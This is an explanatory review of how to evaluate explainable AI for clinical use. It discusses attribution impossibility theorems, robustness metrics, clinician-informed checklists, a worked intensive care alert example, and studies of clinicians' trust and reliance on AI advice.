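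Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general form of this result. When inputs are collinear (one closely tracks another), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked the mathematics with 305 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is good evidence that the result follows from its definitions, but Lean cannot verify that the definitions capture what clinicians need. The researchers propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models. The average is more stable, but a hospital may run only one of those models, and the average may not describe it.

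Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Suppose an alert sounds only when a patient's pulse and breathing rate are both above their limits, and the explanation gives the smallest change that would cancel it. If the patient's pulse is slightly closer to its limit, that change is to pulse, but for an almost identical patient whose breathing rate is slightly closer, it is to breathing rate. The explanation therefore cannot be stable for every small change in the measurements. Including both measurements would avoid the switch but make the explanation longer.

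### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) contains the result most likely to be cited for the strong conclusion. The result covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sum of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

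The theorems concern a person who uses attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher lactate would raise a patient's predicted risk. Sensitivity is how often the person answers yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is how often they answer no when it is no. Someone who guesses at random, saying yes with probability p, has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. If the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, no rule for reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

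Suppose a model uses only lactate to predict risk, and the predicted risk is 10% at a reference lactate of 1 and 45% at the patient's lactate of 4. Completeness requires lactate's attribution to be the difference, 35 percentage points. Two models could both match these predictions, even if risk keeps rising above 4 in one and peaks at 4 in the other. Lactate gets the same attribution in both, so nobody can tell from it whether a small rise in lactate would increase the risk. The theorems show that this kind of ambiguity also arises in models with many inputs.

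These results also apply to finding spurious features, such as the paper's example of a watermark on an X-ray. Likewise, a high attribution for the chest drain does not guarantee that the model would give a different answer without it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The developer could edit the drain out of many X-rays and see whether the predictions change, provided the edited images still look realistic.

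The theorems describe the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for a particular trained model. They also don't cover methods that are not complete in this sense, such as plain gradients. Above all, they concern what a person can infer from attributions, not whether a metric can measure the quality of explanations or whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions. Since the paper recommends a method that does work, its results are a reason to define the task first rather than to give up on evaluation.

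*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that this proof relies on complicated functions made of many linear pieces. It gives another impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and shows that attributing importance to groups of inputs avoids the problem. The two blood pressure measurements would then share a single bar labelled "blood pressure", which might also suit a clinician better than an arbitrary ranking of the two.

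### Auditors, developers and triage nurses

Researchers disagree widely about what to measure. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, the philosopher Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI in 160 publications. The seminar's 20 listed participants tried to make evaluation more consistent by working out which criteria matter for which use. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report the results in *Explainability in Focus* (2025).

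| Criterion | Improving a model | Auditing a system | Choosing a patient for an intensive care bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and stability | Important | Among the most important | Checked before the user study |
| Coverage of many cases | Not listed | Among the most important | Not listed |
| User's actual understanding | Important | Among the most important | Optional |
| Performance of the person with the AI | Important | Not relevant | A main outcome |
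| Reliance | Not listed | Not relevant | A main outcome |
| User satisfaction | Less relevant | Not listed | Asked afterwards |

In the proposed intensive care experiment, a nurse chooses which of ten patients should get the only free bed, sees the AI's ranking and then decides again. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see one of two types of explanation. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers would report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations. For model improvement, the participants proposed that experts correct a tumour classifier on 20 images, three of which it has misclassified, with a comparison group that sees no explanations.

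A score that suits one of these tasks could be useless for another. An explanation might help an auditor find a rare fault after an hour's work but not help a nurse choose a patient in two minutes. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that optimising every criterion at once is rarely feasible, so evaluators have to set priorities for each use.

These priorities are expert judgements, and some are questionable. The seminar's list for auditors includes self-reported trust, but a useful explanation can lower trust, as it should when an auditor learns from it that a model relies on chest drains. Better evidence would come from giving the same explanations to different groups, such as lay people and physicians, and measuring what each group can do with them. Still, the third premise holds if priorities clearly differ between just two uses, as they do between a long audit and an urgent bedside decision.

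### From a score to a decision

The fourth premise is that few researchers have tested explanations with clinicians. Only 10 (8%) of the studies covered by *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* used human-centred validation. Ud Din and colleagues rejected 90 papers at the full-text stage because no healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations.

Studies that involve clinicians often measure their opinions. Ud Din and colleagues found that attribution was more often linked to better perceptions among clinicians, but its relationship with their decisions was less clear. A metric that predicts which heatmap radiologists prefer might therefore fail to predict which one improves their diagnoses.

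To test whether an explanation's score predicts how much it improves clinicians' decisions, researchers would need to show clinicians the same AI output with several explanations that have different scores, and check whether decisions improve more with the higher-scoring ones. Comparing only two explanations would not be enough, because the higher-scoring one could easily do better by chance or for an unrelated reason, such as a clearer layout. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on other tasks before calling the score general, which would be expensive but possible in principle.

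### Testing the mechanism separately

The best argument for general technical metrics is that some parts of an explanation system do not depend on the user. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, distinguish between the algorithm that extracts information from a model and the way a system presents and communicates that information. They argue that researchers should validate the algorithm mainly with computational tests and reserve user studies for the presentation and communication in a particular setting.

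They compare evaluating explainable AI to software testing, in which engineers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally check whether it meets users' needs. If a clinician makes a poor decision with a LIME explanation, the cause could be the way LIME represents the inputs, the altered records it generates, the formula it fits or the chart on the screen. A study of the complete system may not show which of these failed.

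User studies can also give bad explanations high scores. Sokol and Vogt note that an explanation can increase trust even if it has no meaningful content, and can persuade people that they understand a system when they do not. They consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one a wasted effort. On this view, evaluation is still possible in the drain example, because a computational test can establish that the heatmap is faithful. The clinician's objection then reveals either a spurious pattern in the model or a mistake in the clinician's understanding.

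This is a strong answer to the premise about conflicting properties, because it removes the need to combine faithfulness and plausibility in one score. It is also practical, because researchers can rerun a computational test more easily than they can repeat a user study with a changed design. The Dagstuhl participants, including Sokol, agreed that a technical check should come first.

Developers can validate the mechanism without users present, but only after deciding what those users want to know. Testing an attribution requires a reference, and the right one depends on the doctor's question. In the earlier deletion example, switching the reference from a healthy person to the average patient in the unit reversed the rankings.

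Sokol and Vogt also suggest that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only computational validation because researchers have already tested that type with people. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that user studies do not necessarily transfer to other settings. A counterfactual that helped volunteers understand a loan decision, for example, may not help a nurse assess an alert. Sokol and Vogt are not proposing a universal score, since they think XAI is unlikely to have a single formula for evaluation.

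### Robustness as a proxy for clinical relevance

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. The study compared seven metrics across eight post hoc attribution methods and several network architectures. It used two benchmark tasks and structural brain MRI scans from two large collections, UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI).

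The researchers compared the metrics with three measures of clinical relevance: voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of brain tissue at each point in the scan; regional volumetric associations, which concern the sizes of brain regions; and radiologists' assessments. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this clinical evidence, and metrics often reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the explanation.

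Only one metric, which the study calls robustness, did well throughout. It measures how stable explanations are when the network is retrained from different random starting points, whereas the stability score described earlier involves adding noise to one patient's record. Robustness agreed strongly with all three clinical measures, was less affected by architecture and was efficient to compute.

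A plausible reason for this result is that the networks start from different points but train on the same data, so a pattern that appears in all their heatmaps is more likely to come from the data than from chance differences in training. Two of the three clinical measures are also based on brain anatomy, so the finding is less likely to reflect only radiologists' preferences. If the finding holds up, developers could screen many explanation methods before asking radiologists to review any. Developers seldom run such checks now. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found that 62 of 75 studies did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations.

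The proxy could fail in other uses, such as detecting collapsed lungs. If most training images of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, networks may learn to rely on the drain whatever their starting weights. Their heatmaps would agree and receive a high robustness score, although the drain is the wrong clinical evidence. A method that only outlined the shapes in each image would score even higher, because its maps would not depend on the network's weights. Conversely, two sound networks could rely on different but correlated brain regions, and faithful explanations of them would receive a low score.

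These failures are possible but have not been observed, and the brain MRI results suggest that they did not dominate there. But the evidence covers only one type of scan and one family of explanations. Software can align brain scans so that each point corresponds to roughly the same anatomy in every patient, which is much harder with many other images. The study does not directly support using the metric on chest X-rays, vital signs or written rationales. Its clinical measures also cover where evidence of disease lies, but not how a heatmap affects a doctor's diagnosis.

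Moving to a new hospital or patient group tests a model's explanations further than retraining on the same data, which leaves the patients unchanged. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model applied to two data collections, ADNI and OASIS-3. A short cognitive test was the most important clinical input in both, but the less important inputs changed order. The heatmaps changed along with the predictions. SHAP and integrated gradients agreed closely within each collection, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96, so their agreement in one group of patients did not mean that the full explanation carried over to another.

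More encouragingly, the neuroimaging review found three studies that compared explanations from models trained on different data sources, and all three concluded that the explanations were stable. In one, the correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.59. However, these were average maps for a population, whereas a doctor sees the map for one patient.

### Impossible or not yet validated

The case against a single score is strongest when the properties of an explanation conflict and users prioritize them differently. For example, an auditor and a nurse might give different weights to faithfulness and brevity when comparing two explanations with the following scores.

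| | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Brevity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Auditor's total (80% faithfulness, 20% brevity) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Nurse's total (40% faithfulness, 60% brevity) | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The auditor should choose X and the nurse should choose Y, so no single score can rank the two explanations correctly for both people. More generally, if properties conflict and users have different priorities, a fixed score cannot rank every explanation correctly for every use. This goes further than the weak conclusion, and new data about the same two explanations would not change it.

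This still does not show that a general metric is impossible. Such a metric could take the intended use as an input and adjust the weight it gives each property. The efficacy of an explanation is already measured this way, with one definition for every use but an outcome chosen for each. Some explanations are also better than others on every property that matters, so they score higher whatever the weights. A general minimum is also possible, such as a rule that a heatmap must change when the model's parameters are randomized.

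The other two premises support only the weak conclusion, because better test cases could supply more correct answers and a good experiment could show that a score predicts decisions in some group of clinical tasks. The robustness study takes a step in that direction by comparing metrics with clinical evidence instead of assuming that the metrics matter.

A 2026 article in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* takes an approach between the two positions. As summarised in *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, it requires an explanation to be technically robust, adapted to its users and aligned with the clinical task. A developer can test much of the technical robustness in the laboratory and reject a method that fails. Accepting a method for use with patients also requires evidence from its intended users and task.

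## How to choose metrics for a particular clinical use

Someone has to write down an explanation's intended use before evaluators can collect evidence from that use. "Intensive care" is too vague, because it covers both a nurse answering an alert and a team auditing the model.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

Kohl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who ask for explainable software often don't make clear what they want. They proposed a fixed form for the request, which states that a system must be explainable for a certain group, in a certain context, with respect to one aspect of what needs explaining. For two uses of the intensive care alert, the form might look like this.

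| Part of the form | Bedside use | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Nurses and junior doctors in the unit | A hospital team that checks models before purchase |
| Context | One alert among several patients, two minutes to respond | Stored records, a week of work, permission to rerun the model |
| Thing to explain | One patient's alert | The model's behaviour across all patients |
| Aspect | Which measurements to check first | Which inputs the model relies on, including improper ones |

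An evaluator choosing metrics needs to define context more broadly than the clinical setting. The context of use consists of the user, the task, the decision, the patients, the time available and the consequences of errors. A change in any of these can change which explanation is best.

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, report that Chazette and colleagues criticised the form for leaving open what exactly needs explaining. Their alternative adds an explainer, who gives the person information that enables them to understand. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) similarly holds that an explanation that exists only in theory is not enough, although a human expert can provide it. A model might therefore be explainable to an auditor who can telephone its developer, but not to a nurse on a night shift who cannot reach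 the developer.

A later paper, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), divides the request into parts that an engineer can check. Two are very demanding. First, the information must help any representative of the group to understand, so a higher average score is not enough if some nurses are still confused. Second, the explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. Nobody has such models for a large neural network, so in practice a faithfulness test has to replace that proof.

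All of these definitions are about understanding, but a clinician can understand an alert better and still make the same decision. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible. They also warn against comparing explanation methods only with each other, because the best of several useless methods would still rank first.

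### From the purpose to a threshold

Suppose a hospital wants the bedside explanation to reduce the time staff spend on false alerts. The decision is whether to go and examine the patient now. There are two possible errors: an unnecessary review, which takes a nurse away from other patients, and a dismissed alert for a patient who then deteriorates. The second is far worse, and the hospital has to say how much worse before it can choose an outcome. If staff would accept 20 unnecessary reviews to avoid one missed deterioration, the net gain from the explanation is

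G = R − 20 × M

where R is the number of unnecessary reviews it prevents per 100 alerts and M is the number of extra deteriorations that staff miss. Both compare staff who see the risk score and the explanation with staff who see only the score.

Suppose 30 of every 100 alerts are real. With the score alone, staff respond to 27 of the 30 real alerts and 50 of the 70 false ones, so they make the right decision 47 times. With the explanation, they respond to 26 real alerts and 40 false ones, so they make the right decision 56 times. Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, but G is 10 − 20, or −10. An evaluator who chose accuracy as the outcome would recommend an explanation that is harmful by the hospital's own standard.

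Next, the hospital sets a threshold. It might require a net gain of at least 5 per 100 alerts, to justify the training and screen space, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. The confidence interval matters because a single missed patient changes G by 20, so a study of 100 alerts could easily give a good or bad result by chance. The hospital has to set both conditions before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it could easily justify accepting a smaller gain, such as 3.

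A trial that measures this outcome is expensive, so developers also need cheaper measures to rule out poor explanations earlier. Several published frameworks offer criteria for this.

### What users ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency doctors imagined a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. Each doctor then described what they would want to know.

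Clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, how certain the model was and what change over time had led to the alarm. Some suggested that the system should stay silent unless it was very certain, because staff already ignore many alarms. They thought examples of similar past patients would help with diagnosis, but that both these examples and counterfactuals would be a distraction in intensive care, where there are only minutes to act.

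Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three metrics from these interviews. Domain-appropriate representation means the explanation suits the task and leaves out what staff already know or can't use. For instance, age may be an important input, but showing it doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age. Potential actionability means the explanation can inform what the clinician does next, such as ordering a blood test. Consistency means the explanation changes noticeably when the prediction does, but not when developers change only the model's design.

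These are reasonable criteria for the bedside alert, but the evidence for them is limited. The doctors came from one hospital, most already knew about clinical machine learning, and they reacted to hypothetical alarms. The researchers also left open whether meeting the criteria would make a tool more useful or keep clinicians using it.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale for six uses, including decision support and model auditing. They then asked similar questions of 32 people with experience of financial investment. The table shows some of the combined averages.

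| Criterion | Decision support | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Is open about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Compact | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Completeness differed most, ranking third of 12 for auditing and tenth for decision support. Faithfulness ranked near the top for both. Compactness ranked last for decision support, so the results do not support Liao and colleagues' suggestion, earlier in the paper, that a lay person using decision support might give up some faithfulness for a shorter explanation.

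The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between medical diagnosis and the four other applications in the survey, such as hiring and loans. But each expert saw only one application, so about seven people rated medical diagnosis, too few to rule out that medicine is different. The investors had no clinical decision to make, and nobody in either group rated explanations under time pressure, so the low score for compactness might well differ among nurses with two minutes to respond.

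The paper also gives advice on matching tests to criteria. If clinicians mainly need to know when a prediction is uncertain, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can judge this from the explanation. Asking volunteers to predict the model's output is the wrong test for this purpose, because someone can predict the output correctly without knowing how reliable it is.

### Criteria for medical images, applied to 16 methods

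*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) orders its criteria to reduce the need for trade-offs. Developers first choose a form of explanation that clinicians can understand without technical knowledge and that is relevant to their reasoning. They then choose a method that produces this form truthfully, with informative plausibility and within the time clinicians can wait. Truthfulness (also called faithfulness) comes before plausibility, so a method that misrepresents the model can't make up for it with convincing explanations.

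Informative plausibility measures whether explanations look reasonable when the AI is right and odd when it is wrong, while ordinary plausibility measures only how reasonable they look. The difference matters because doctors tend to accept an AI's answer when its explanation looks reasonable and doubt it when the explanation looks odd. A method that always highlighted the tumour would be highly plausible, but its heatmaps would not help a doctor notice an error.

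The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on two tasks: grading brain tumours and finding tears in the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee. Both tasks used several types or views of MRI scan for each patient. In a user study of the brain tumour task, 30 neurosurgeons easily understood that a heatmap marks important regions, but the highlighted areas puzzled them because a heatmap doesn't describe what is abnormal there. The researchers judged the heatmaps understandable but only partly relevant.

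To measure truthfulness, they ran a deletion test, which removes the parts of a scan that the heatmap marks as important. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing parts at random. A score of 0 means that a heatmap does no better than a random one. The best methods scored about 0.5 on brain tumours, but every method scored about 0 on knees. The ranking of methods on one task did not significantly predict their ranking on the other.

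No method passed the test of informative plausibility either. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, came closest. On brain tumour scans, its median plausibility score was 0.55 when the model was right and 0.24 when it was wrong, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on the difference. It also took nearly half an hour per scan, whereas Grad-CAM took less than a second. On knee images, plausibility was about the same for right and wrong predictions with every method.

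Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was fit for clinical use. The evidence is strong for the knee task, where the heatmaps did not beat random ones. It is weaker for brain tumours, because the researchers had no benchmark for how truthful a heatmap must be and acknowledged that the required level may depend on the task. A threshold set in advance would have settled this. The knee model was also mediocre, which may have made its heatmaps harder to test. The results might also change if the removed regions were replaced with something different.

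Guided backpropagation was one of the most truthful methods on brain tumours, even though it had failed the weight test. It also did best on artificial scans where the tumour's shape determined the right answer, a task that favours any method that outlines shapes. Developers should therefore run the weight test as well.

### A checklist with clinical rating scales

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025, is not limited to images. The checklist has 14 items in four categories: the explanation's purpose, its clinical attributes, its decision attributes (such as consistency and confidence) and model attributes (such as bias).

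Clinicians rate three clinical attributes on four-point scales. For actionability, the options are "not actionable", "slightly actionable", "actionable" and "highly actionable". The scales have no neutral midpoint, so each clinician has to choose one side of the scale. The checklist's developers advise against adding up the three ratings, because an explanation can be relevant without being actionable. They give the example of a long hospital stay, which indicates a higher risk of deterioration but which clinicians cannot act on. They recommend showing only highly relevant, actionable factors on screens for clinicians.

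They also recommend asking several experts. The neurosurgeons in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed poorly about the quality of heatmaps, scoring 0.53 on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.67. An average rating from two or three clinicians could therefore depend mostly on which clinicians were asked.

The checklist marks all 14 items as relevant to both development and clinical evaluation, so these marks don't help evaluators choose among them. The thresholds for the ratings depend on the intended use, and the checklist doesn't fix them. Its developers call it provisional and plan a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. The developers expect trials at several institutions to follow.

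The frameworks overlap less than their vocabulary suggests.

| What an evaluator might measure | Tonekaboni and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | CLIX-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No separate metric | Required before plausibility | Rated highest overall | No separate item |
| Stability | Part of consistency | No separate criterion | Included | Part of consistency |
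| Agreement with clinical knowledge | Part of the case for trust | Only if it reveals errors | Rated low | Four-point scale |
| Help with the next step | Potential actionability | Part of clinical relevance | Included | Four-point scale |
| Uncertainty | Wanted by clinicians, but not a metric | No separate criterion | Of the AI's output | Of the explanation |
| Effect on decisions, compared with the same output alone | No | No | No | No |

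For images, CLIX-M suggests assessing its correctness item by overlap with known relevant regions, which measures plausibility. An evaluator who used only the checklist could approve an explanation that misrepresents the model. The gap in the last row is even more important, because none of the frameworks requires anyone to measure whether the explanation changes decisions. An evaluator has to add that outcome from the steps described earlier.

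### A graph instead of a standard explanation

Interviews and checklists depend on clinicians being able to say what they need. Sporsem and colleagues describe a project in Norway where clinicians could not. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team developing a system to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that specialists usually cannot diagnose with confidence until a child is one to two years old. The model analyses a three-minute video of a baby's movements and gives a risk from 0 to 100%.

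The developers had already tried standard XAI methods, but the explanations had not satisfied clinicians. Asking the clinicians what they wanted did not help either, because they found it hard to imagine an AI system in the abstract. The team therefore tested the system with three clinicians and nine infants, starting with no explanations, to see what questions came up. To protect the infants, the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care.

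The clinicians agreed with the first prediction, a 1% risk, and had no questions. The second prediction was also 1%, but they had seen some slightly worrying signs, and one specialist asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. Around the same time, the developers watched the three clinicians disagree about another infant. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip until her colleagues saw the sign too.

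This gave the team the idea for a simple graph that showed the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video. The third infant's overall risk was 8%, and the graph showed a rise in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist and judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence. The graph showed them where to look, though not which features the model had used, so that they could compare the model's output with their own assessment. Sporsem and colleagues call this kind of need an evaluative requirement.

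The system predicted a risk of 76% for the eighth infant, although the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist first thought she had missed something, so she watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The study is good evidence about how to find out what clinicians need. In Kohl and colleagues' terms, the developers had the right group but the wrong aspect. They wanted to explain which patterns the model used, but the clinicians wanted to know when in the video the risk appeared. The study also casts some doubt on relying only on interviews, as Tonekaboni and colleagues did, although the doctors in Toronto knew more about machine learning.

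The study is much weaker evidence that the graph works. The researchers did not compare the graph with a heatmap or with the overall risk alone. They also do not report whether any of the nine infants developed cerebral palsy, so the second look at the eighth infant may have been valuable or may have caused needless worry. They warn that clinicians may read their own reasoning into the graph and think they understand a model that works quite differently. Two of the researchers were members of the project they studied, and one may benefit financially if the system goes on sale.

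Evaluators running a trial of the graph could draw on the project to choose measures that a general list would probably miss. They could record how often clinicians replay the marked stretches, how long replaying takes and, once the diagnoses are known, whether it leads clinicians to correct more errors than they introduce.

### One explanation, two sets of metrics

The intensive care alert shows how far two sets of metrics can differ. Suppose its developers followed the advice in CLIX-M, so the screen shows a risk score and the three most important factors that staff can act on. For one patient, the model predicts a risk of 60%, which is 50 points above the reference. SHAP attributes 16 of those points to a blood test that a doctor ordered at night, 14 to fast breathing, 10 to low oxygen, 6 to a high pulse and 4 to everything else. The screen shows breathing, oxygen and pulse but not the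 blood test order, because no nurse can act on it.

The hospital tests this display for bedside use. The thresholds and results here are invented, but each measure is based on that setting.

| Bedside measure | Threshold set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the three factors lowers the risk more than replacing three other vital signs or test results at random | In 90% of alerts | 93%, pass |
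| Clinicians rate the factors "actionable" or "highly actionable" | 80% of ratings | 86%, pass |
| Extra time to decide, compared with the score alone | At most 15 seconds | 9 seconds, pass |
| Net gain per 100 alerts (G), compared with the score alone | At least 5, with the whole confidence interval above 0 | 8 (interval 2 to 14), pass |

The net gain of 8 comes from 16 fewer unnecessary reviews per 100 alerts, partly offset by 0.4 extra missed deteriorations. The hospital would also want to know whether staff rely on the alert when it is wrong, and would need to measure that separately.

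The audit team, whose task is to find out whether the model depends on anything improper, then tests the same display. The developers train ten versions of the model, each with a known fault, such as raising the predicted risk for everyone on a particular ward. The auditors try to find each fault using the display.

| Audit measure | Threshold set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations give the same top factors | For 95% of patients | 98%, pass |
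| Factors on the screen account for the total attribution | At least 90% on average | 60%, fail |
| Predictions that come with an explanation | At least 99% | 12%, fail |
| Planted faults that auditors find | At least 8 of 10 | 1 of 10, fail |

For the patient above, the three factors on the screen account for 30 of the 50 points, or 60%. The screen omits the factor an auditor most needs to see, which is whether a blood test was ordered at night. Doctors tend to order night-time tests when they are already worried, so the model may be learning from their concern rather than the patient's condition. If the hospital introduced routine night-time tests, the system could start to raise false alerts. The display also covers only patients with an alert, so an auditor cannot use it to investigate the ones the model missed.

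The failure is in the display, and the SHAP calculation behind it may still be correct. The developers could give the auditors every attribution for every patient and let them rerun the model with altered records. That version might pass the audit but be unusable at the bedside, because a nurse would have to read dozens of bars.

If most of a patient's risk comes from the night-time order, the bedside screen will show three fairly mild readings, and a nurse might dismiss a real alert. Such patients may be too rare to affect the average result, so the hospital should decide in advance to report their results separately.

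### Can anyone still compare results?

If every hospital chooses its own metrics, buyers may be unable to compare products, because one vendor could report decision time and another clinician ratings. Choosing metrics for each setting also makes it easier to report only favorable results. Suppose an explanation has no effect, and a researcher tests it on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one does, the researcher can claim that it was the measure that mattered in that setting.

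Using the same metric everywhere would not solve the comparison problem. Researchers used the same formula for brain tumours and knees, but a high score on one task was weak evidence about the other. Comparisons are more informative within one context, such as between two intensive care alerts that the same kind of staff use for the same decision. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* similarly anticipates that each field will eventually develop its own standard of what must be explainable to whom.

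Across contexts, developers could still report a shared technical minimum. For feature attribution, this might include the following:

- a faithfulness score compared with that of a random explanation, and the replacement values behind it;
- the result of the weight test, if the model is a neural network;
- the agreement between repeated runs;
- the time needed to produce one explanation.

The comparison with a random explanation is especially useful because a score of zero means "no better than random" for every task. Even the minimal requirement of beating a random explanation would have ruled out the heatmaps for the knee model. CLIX-M could supply much of the rest of a common report, including the purpose, clinical ratings and known limitations, if its developers added an item for faithfulness.

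Pre-registration guards against selective reporting. Researchers publish a dated plan before they collect results, as is routine for clinical trials. For an explanation, researchers would specify the context of use, the main outcome, the comparison, the threshold and every secondary measure, then report on all of these, including the failures. In the example above, the vendor could not publish the four bedside passes and leave out an audit it had also planned.

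These rules have gaps. Pre-registration works well for a new study with clinicians, but a developer can quickly run a technical test on stored data and then register the plan afterwards. For such tests, an independent evaluator with unseen cases would be a better safeguard. A vendor can also register an easy context, with experienced staff, plenty of time and typical patients, and then sell the product to a crowded unit. Pre-registration also doesn't make a measure valid, so a plan can commit researchers to one that has nothing to do with patient care.

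No rule can settle how to weigh one error against another, either. A second hospital might consider a missed deterioration as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews instead of 20. With the same trial results, its net gain would be 16 − 50 × 0.4, or −4, and it should reject the explanation that the first hospital accepted. Researchers can at least publish the counts of missed deteriorations and unnecessary reviews separately, so each hospital can apply its own weights. In this example, the explanation benefits only hospitals that would accept fewer than 40 unnecessary reviews to avoid one missed deterioration.

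## How to measure trust and reliance

The bedside test of the intensive care alert did not measure whether staff follow the alert when it is wrong. Asking staff whether they trust the system may not show this either, because a nurse may distrust the alert and still act on it if ignoring it would be hard to justify afterwards.

### Five outcomes that studies confuse

| Outcome | What it is | A typical measure |
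|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that the system will help under uncertainty | Agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" |
| Reliance | How far the system's output changes or determines a decision | The difference between answers given before and after seeing the output |
| Confidence | A user's belief that their own decision is correct | A rating for each case, from 1 to 5 or as a percentage |
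| Satisfaction | How content a user is with the system or explanation | A questionnaire at the end |
| Understanding | The ability to interpret the explanation, or to work out how the model behaves | Questions with right and wrong answers |

The same person can score high on some measures and low on others. A doctor might read a SHAP chart correctly and like its design, but conclude from it that the model is poor and ignore the prediction.

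*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Of these, 33 measured understanding, about 30 measured trust, 22 measured confidence, 11 measured satisfaction and only two measured reliance.

The figure for reliance is so low partly because the reviewers defined it as willingness to hand control of a decision to the machine. Some studies claimed to measure reliance but recorded how much users changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output. The reviewers classified this as "explanation power", the capacity of an explanation to make the user accept a prediction. They list ten studies that measured it by changes in users' judgements or by agreement with the system, and most of these would count as reliance studies under the definition in the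 table. The term can also mislead, because users may change their minds in response to the prediction rather than the explanation.

The questionnaires also overlap. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list "I feel very confident about using the system" as a measure of confidence, although it is about the system rather than a decision. They list an item on whether a bar chart is easy to interpret under both mental effort and understanding. One of the two reliance studies asked doctors whether they would test a patient's visual field less often if they had the algorithm's predictions, which measures intention rather than behaviour.

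Most of the studies used their own questions and almost none reused earlier ones, so a trust score of 4 out of 5 in one study is not comparable with a 4 in another. Seventeen studies measured understanding only by asking users whether they understood, even though people tend to overestimate how well they understand. A better test for the intensive care alert would be to ask a nurse how the risk score would change if the patient's pulse were normal, and then run the model to check the answer.

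### What a trust score predicts

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and reliance in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong in five of the 24 cases. Afterwards, the dermatologists answered five questions about their trust in the AI. They saw no explanations, so the study is about reliance on AI advice alone.

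Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept correct advice that contradicted them, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice. Trust was therefore associated with following the AI in general, not with recognising when it was right. The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in accepting correct advice, but its test statistics imply about 6%.

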